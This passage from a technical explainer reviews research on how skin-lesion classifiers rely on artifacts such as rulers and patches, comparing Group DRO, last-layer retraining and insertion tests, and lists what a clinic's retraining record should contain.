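Bissoto and colleagues built such test sets for their 2022 study and called them trap sets. They divided ISIC images into training and test sets so that the correlations between artifacts and melanoma had opposite signs in the two. A bias level from 0 to 1 sets the probability that they placed an image deliberately instead of at random. The table gives the correlations at the two extremes for six of the seven artifacts.

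| Artifact | Training, bias 0 | Test, bias 0 | Training, bias 1 | Test, bias 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Dark corners | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.36 | −0.44 |
| Hair | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.28 | 0.30 |
| Ink markings | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Patches | −0.14 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.32 |

The correlations reversed for rulers, dark corners, hair and ink, but kept the same sign in both sets for gel bubbles and patches. A network that used patches as evidence against melanoma would even score better on the trap test by doing so.

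Bissoto and colleagues ran Group DRO on the full set of groups described earlier, which crosses all seven artifacts with the class. They chose the settings using a random part of the training data, so the validation images had the same bias as the training images. The table gives the AUC at the highest bias level, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| ERM | 0.58 |
| Group DRO | 0.68 |
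| ERM, noise background at test time | just over 0.72 |
| Group DRO, noise background at test time | 0.74 |

For the noise-background test, the researchers changed only the test images. They outlined each lesion, replaced everything outside the outline with random colored pixels, and enlarged the lesion to fill the frame. This raised the AUC of ERM by about 14 points, more than Group DRO gained over ERM on unmodified images. On the modified images, Group DRO scored only about two points higher than ERM. The ERM network had apparently learned a good deal about lesions, but the artifacts had more influence on its predictions whenever they were visible.

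At low bias levels, Group DRO did worse than ERM. Bissoto and colleagues attribute this to ERM's use of the artifacts. The ruler data show the same kind of drop in performance when doctors keep using rulers as before.

With a single artifact, a reversed test set is another mixture of the four groups, so its accuracy gives no information beyond the four group accuracies, but its AUC does. The clinic can measure how well the classifier ranks test cancers without a ruler above test benign lesions with one. In the simplified example, this AUC is 0.445 for the classifier that uses the ruler and 0.921 for one that ignores it.

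Removing the artifact from the test set gives another measure of reliance. *ICON decomposition* (2026) inserts a synthetic artifact into some of the ISIC images of one class and trains a network on the result. It then measures reliance as the network's balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) on test images altered in the same way, minus that on clean ones. For the clinic, the corresponding figure is balanced accuracy on the usual mix of images minus that on images without a ruler. It falls from 23.8 points before retraining to about 3.5 after.

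### Images from other places

A classifier that passes both tests may still depend on something specific to the hospital that supplied its training images. Bissoto and colleagues tested their networks on four outside collections: PH2 (200 dermoscopic images), PAD-UFES-20 (531 ordinary clinical photographs), and the dermoscopic and clinical halves of Derm7pt (872 and 839 images).

Group DRO without the noise background beat ERM on PH2 at every level of training bias, and on the clinical half of Derm7pt when the training bias was high. It did not improve on ERM on the dermoscopic half. Adding the noise background helped consistently on PAD-UFES-20 and lowered the results on the other three test sets.

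The researchers then looked at which artifacts each collection contains. PH2 has dark corners and PAD-UFES-20 has ink markings, both of which were in the training data. Derm7pt has few dark corners and a different style of ruler. The researchers conclude that the networks had learned to ignore the artifacts in the training data, not to rely on clinically meaningful features.

They state in their abstract that performance improved only on test sets with artifacts like those in training. The gain on clinical Derm7pt at high bias does not fit this claim well, and they call the outside results very noisy. But the pattern they describe is plausible, because there is no reason to expect Group DRO to protect against an artifact that never defined a group.

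They also suggest that the results with the noise background may have been poor because the ordinary networks had been using other weak cues in the background of the outside images. If so, even the networks' modest scores on those images were too optimistic.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei found that the camera can also affect a classifier's performance. They trained a network to unlearn the original dimensions of its images, which roughly identify the camera. Its AUC rose from 0.768 to 0.857 on 852 clinical photographs from the Asan collection, but barely changed on dermoscopic images from the Interactive Atlas (0.819 to 0.817). Unlearning rulers or ink as well did not improve the results overall.

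An outside test combines the effects of many differences between hospitals, so it cannot show which one caused a failure. The clinic should first count the artifacts in the outside images, then report accuracy separately for images with and without each artifact. It should also repeat the insertion test with the other hospital's rulers.

### What the features still contain

Retraining can change a network's answers without changing much of what it detects. Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation*, using the colored patches in the ISIC images, which they call bandages. They pasted bandages onto malignant images to create a group of 100 cancers with a bandage, while the other three groups had about 5,000 images each.

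| Accuracy (%) | Average of groups | Worst group | Cancers with a bandage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.3 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Reweighting | 79.3 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 87.1 | 75.8 | 86.5 |
| Group DRO | 84.6 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Group DRO with size adjustment | 86.6 | 78.6 | 80.3 |
| Group DRO with unlearning, then a refitted classifier | 86.3 | 80.0 | 81.3 |

Kumar and colleagues examined the features by sorting the images into clusters and measuring how close each cluster came to containing only one group. If the network no longer distinguished images with a bandage from those without, the groups would mix. With Group DRO, the groups stayed almost as separate as with ERM, although worst-group accuracy rose by 20 points.

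Combining Group DRO with an unlearning output mixed the groups, but worst-group accuracy was only 1.4 points higher than with size-adjusted Group DRO, whose results varied by about one point between runs. Removing information about the bandage from the features added little once the classifier had stopped depending on it.

The study also showed why the clinic should save the group weights during training. Plain Group DRO raised the weights of the two groups without a bandage instead of the weight of the 100 cancers, because the loss on those cancers fell quickly. The size adjustment moved most of the weight onto those 100 cancers.

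Features that still encode a ruler do no harm if the final layer does not use them. Last-layer retraining depends on this. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) notes that such retraining leaves the misleading attribute just as easy to read from the features. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, distinguish what a classifier encodes from what its final layer could use.

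Their test starts with the mean features of each class with and without the artifact. The difference between the two means, scaled to length 1 after a correction for the class direction, is a vector $u$. If an image has features $h$ and its class has mean features $\mu$, the test changes the features to

$$h' = h + \beta\, u\,\big(u \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

and runs them through the original final layer. With $\beta = 2$, this triples the image's own component along the artifact direction. The table shows how far worst-group accuracy then falls. The third data set asks for the size of a dog, with indoor or outdoor backgrounds as the shortcut.

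| Fall in worst-group accuracy (points) | Waterbirds | CelebA | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 7.3 | 22.8 | 31.4 |
| Group DRO | 8.7 | 23.7 | 10.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | 9.2 | 24.5 | 11.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 7.1 | 26.8 | 11.4 |
| Whole network trained on balanced groups | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds could not fall much because it was already 11.8%. Moving the features in random directions had almost no effect. On ISIC images with a date stamp added mainly to melanomas, last-layer retraining lost 31.8 points, while the main change for Group DRO was that it misclassified more stamped images of other lesions as melanoma.

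This is a stress test, since real photographs may never triple the ruler's signal. The network trained on balanced groups resisted the change best, but its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 50.3% before the change, so the test does not measure a classifier's quality. A bad result is a reason to run more insertion tests with larger or more conspicuous rulers.

### A reproduction of last-layer retraining on skin images

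Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated last-layer retraining on Waterbirds and on the ISIC images with colored patches. The method worked as published on Waterbirds, raising accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.9% to 92.6%. No cancer image in the ISIC training data had a patch, so they pasted patches onto 60 cancer images for validation and 479 for testing. They also took the images for refitting from the validation set.

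| Accuracy (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

The researchers report that worst-group performance rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they define the worst group as the one that did worst before retraining. After retraining, benign lesions without a patch did worst, at 77.7%. Kumar and colleagues also found that last-layer retraining created a new worst group.

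The last row is less convincing than the researchers suggest. After retraining, a patch raises accuracy by 18 points on benign lesions and by 13 points on cancers, so the classifier seems to treat it as evidence for the correct class in both cases. In both the refitting and test images, the patches on benign lesions were real and those on cancers were pasted in, so the new final layer may have learned to tell the two kinds apart. If so, the 98.6% is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on a cancer with a real patch.

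Le and colleagues instead looked for remaining shortcuts by examining what individual features responded to. Retraining had set 96% of the final layer's weights to zero on the ISIC images. Some of the dropped features responded only to patches or the edges of the image. Some of the kept features responded only to the lesion, but others responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Heatmaps of some patched benign images still highlighted the patch, though less than the lesion.

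Heatmaps may be inaccurate, and findings on one collection may not hold for others. Bissoto and colleagues compared heatmaps using hand-picked examples. Group DRO often moved the highlighted area from a ruler to the lesion, and less often from the lesion to a ruler. Heatmaps are a good source of ideas for what to insert next, but a few chosen images cannot show how often a classifier uses an artifact.

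### Shortcuts that take the ruler's place

Li and colleagues tested what happens when a classifier can use two shortcuts and the labels cover only one. They pasted cars onto city or country backgrounds and added an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The classifier had to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time.

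The table shows how far accuracy falls below its level on the training mix when the background, the object or both do not match the car.

| Fall in accuracy (points) | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

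When Group DRO had labels for only one shortcut, the accuracy drop caused by the other more than doubled. Subsampling did even worse, losing 60.2 points of accuracy when it had labels for only the object shortcut and the background did not match the class. This doesn't show up in worst-group accuracy, because the worst group is the one in which both shortcuts mislead, and accuracy on that group improved in every case.

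Li and colleagues describe the effect as a greater reliance on the remaining shortcut. Alavi's explanation does not require greater reliance. In a simplified linear model, the score for the correct class is the support from the object, plus the support from shortcuts that point to the right class, minus the support from shortcuts that point to the wrong one. Removing a shortcut also removes its support from the images where it helped.

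Suppose a cancer's appearance adds 1 to the classifier's log-odds of cancer. Suppose also that a ruler adds 2.2, the absence of a ruler subtracts 2.2, and dark corners add or subtract 1.5.

| Cancer photographed with | Log-odds before | Log-odds after removing the ruler's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler and dark corners | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Ruler only | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| Dark corners only | 0.3 | 2.5 |
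| Neither | −2.7 | −0.5 |

The lowest score rises from −2.7 to −0.5, but the classifier now misses cancers that have a ruler and no dark corners, and it uses dark corners as much as before. Alavi saw the same pattern in real bird photographs with two shortcuts, a background and a watermark. Training on images with randomized backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4% but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomizing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

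The clinic can tell the two explanations apart by adding dark corners to the same images and comparing the change in log-odds for the old and the retrained classifier. If the change is larger for the retrained classifier, it relies on dark corners more than the old one did. This can happen when balancing the ruler groups strengthens another correlation, as in the earlier example of a camera that produces dark corners. The clinic should repeat the insertion test for each artifact it can recognize, starting with the seven that Bissoto and colleagues labeled, and add to the group definitions any that turn out to matter.

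### What a record of the retraining should state

Bissoto and colleagues ask that future data sets describe their possible sources of spurious correlation, and Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei recommend recording the camera model for every image. A record of the retrained classifier should include that information and the following:

- What counted as a ruler, who or what labeled the images, and the error rate in a checked sample.
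- The number of images and patients in each group for training, validation and testing, including groups with none.
- The training method and its settings, how many settings and random seeds the clinic compared, and the measure it used to choose between them.
- The accuracy of every group before and after retraining, with the cut-off and the number of test images. Alavi also advises reporting every combination of misleading shortcuts, not only the worst one.
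- For each insertion test, the objects and controls used, the average change in log-odds, and the share of answers that changed in each direction.
- Results on reversed and outside test sets, with the frequency of each artifact in them.
- Which test images contain pasted or painted-over artifacts.
- The artifacts that the clinic looked for and did not find, and those it did not test.
- The cameras, ruler designs and clinics that the images came from.

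The clinic should keep the insertion images with the record so it can test every later version of the classifier on them. It can add new images when it buys different rulers or a new camera.
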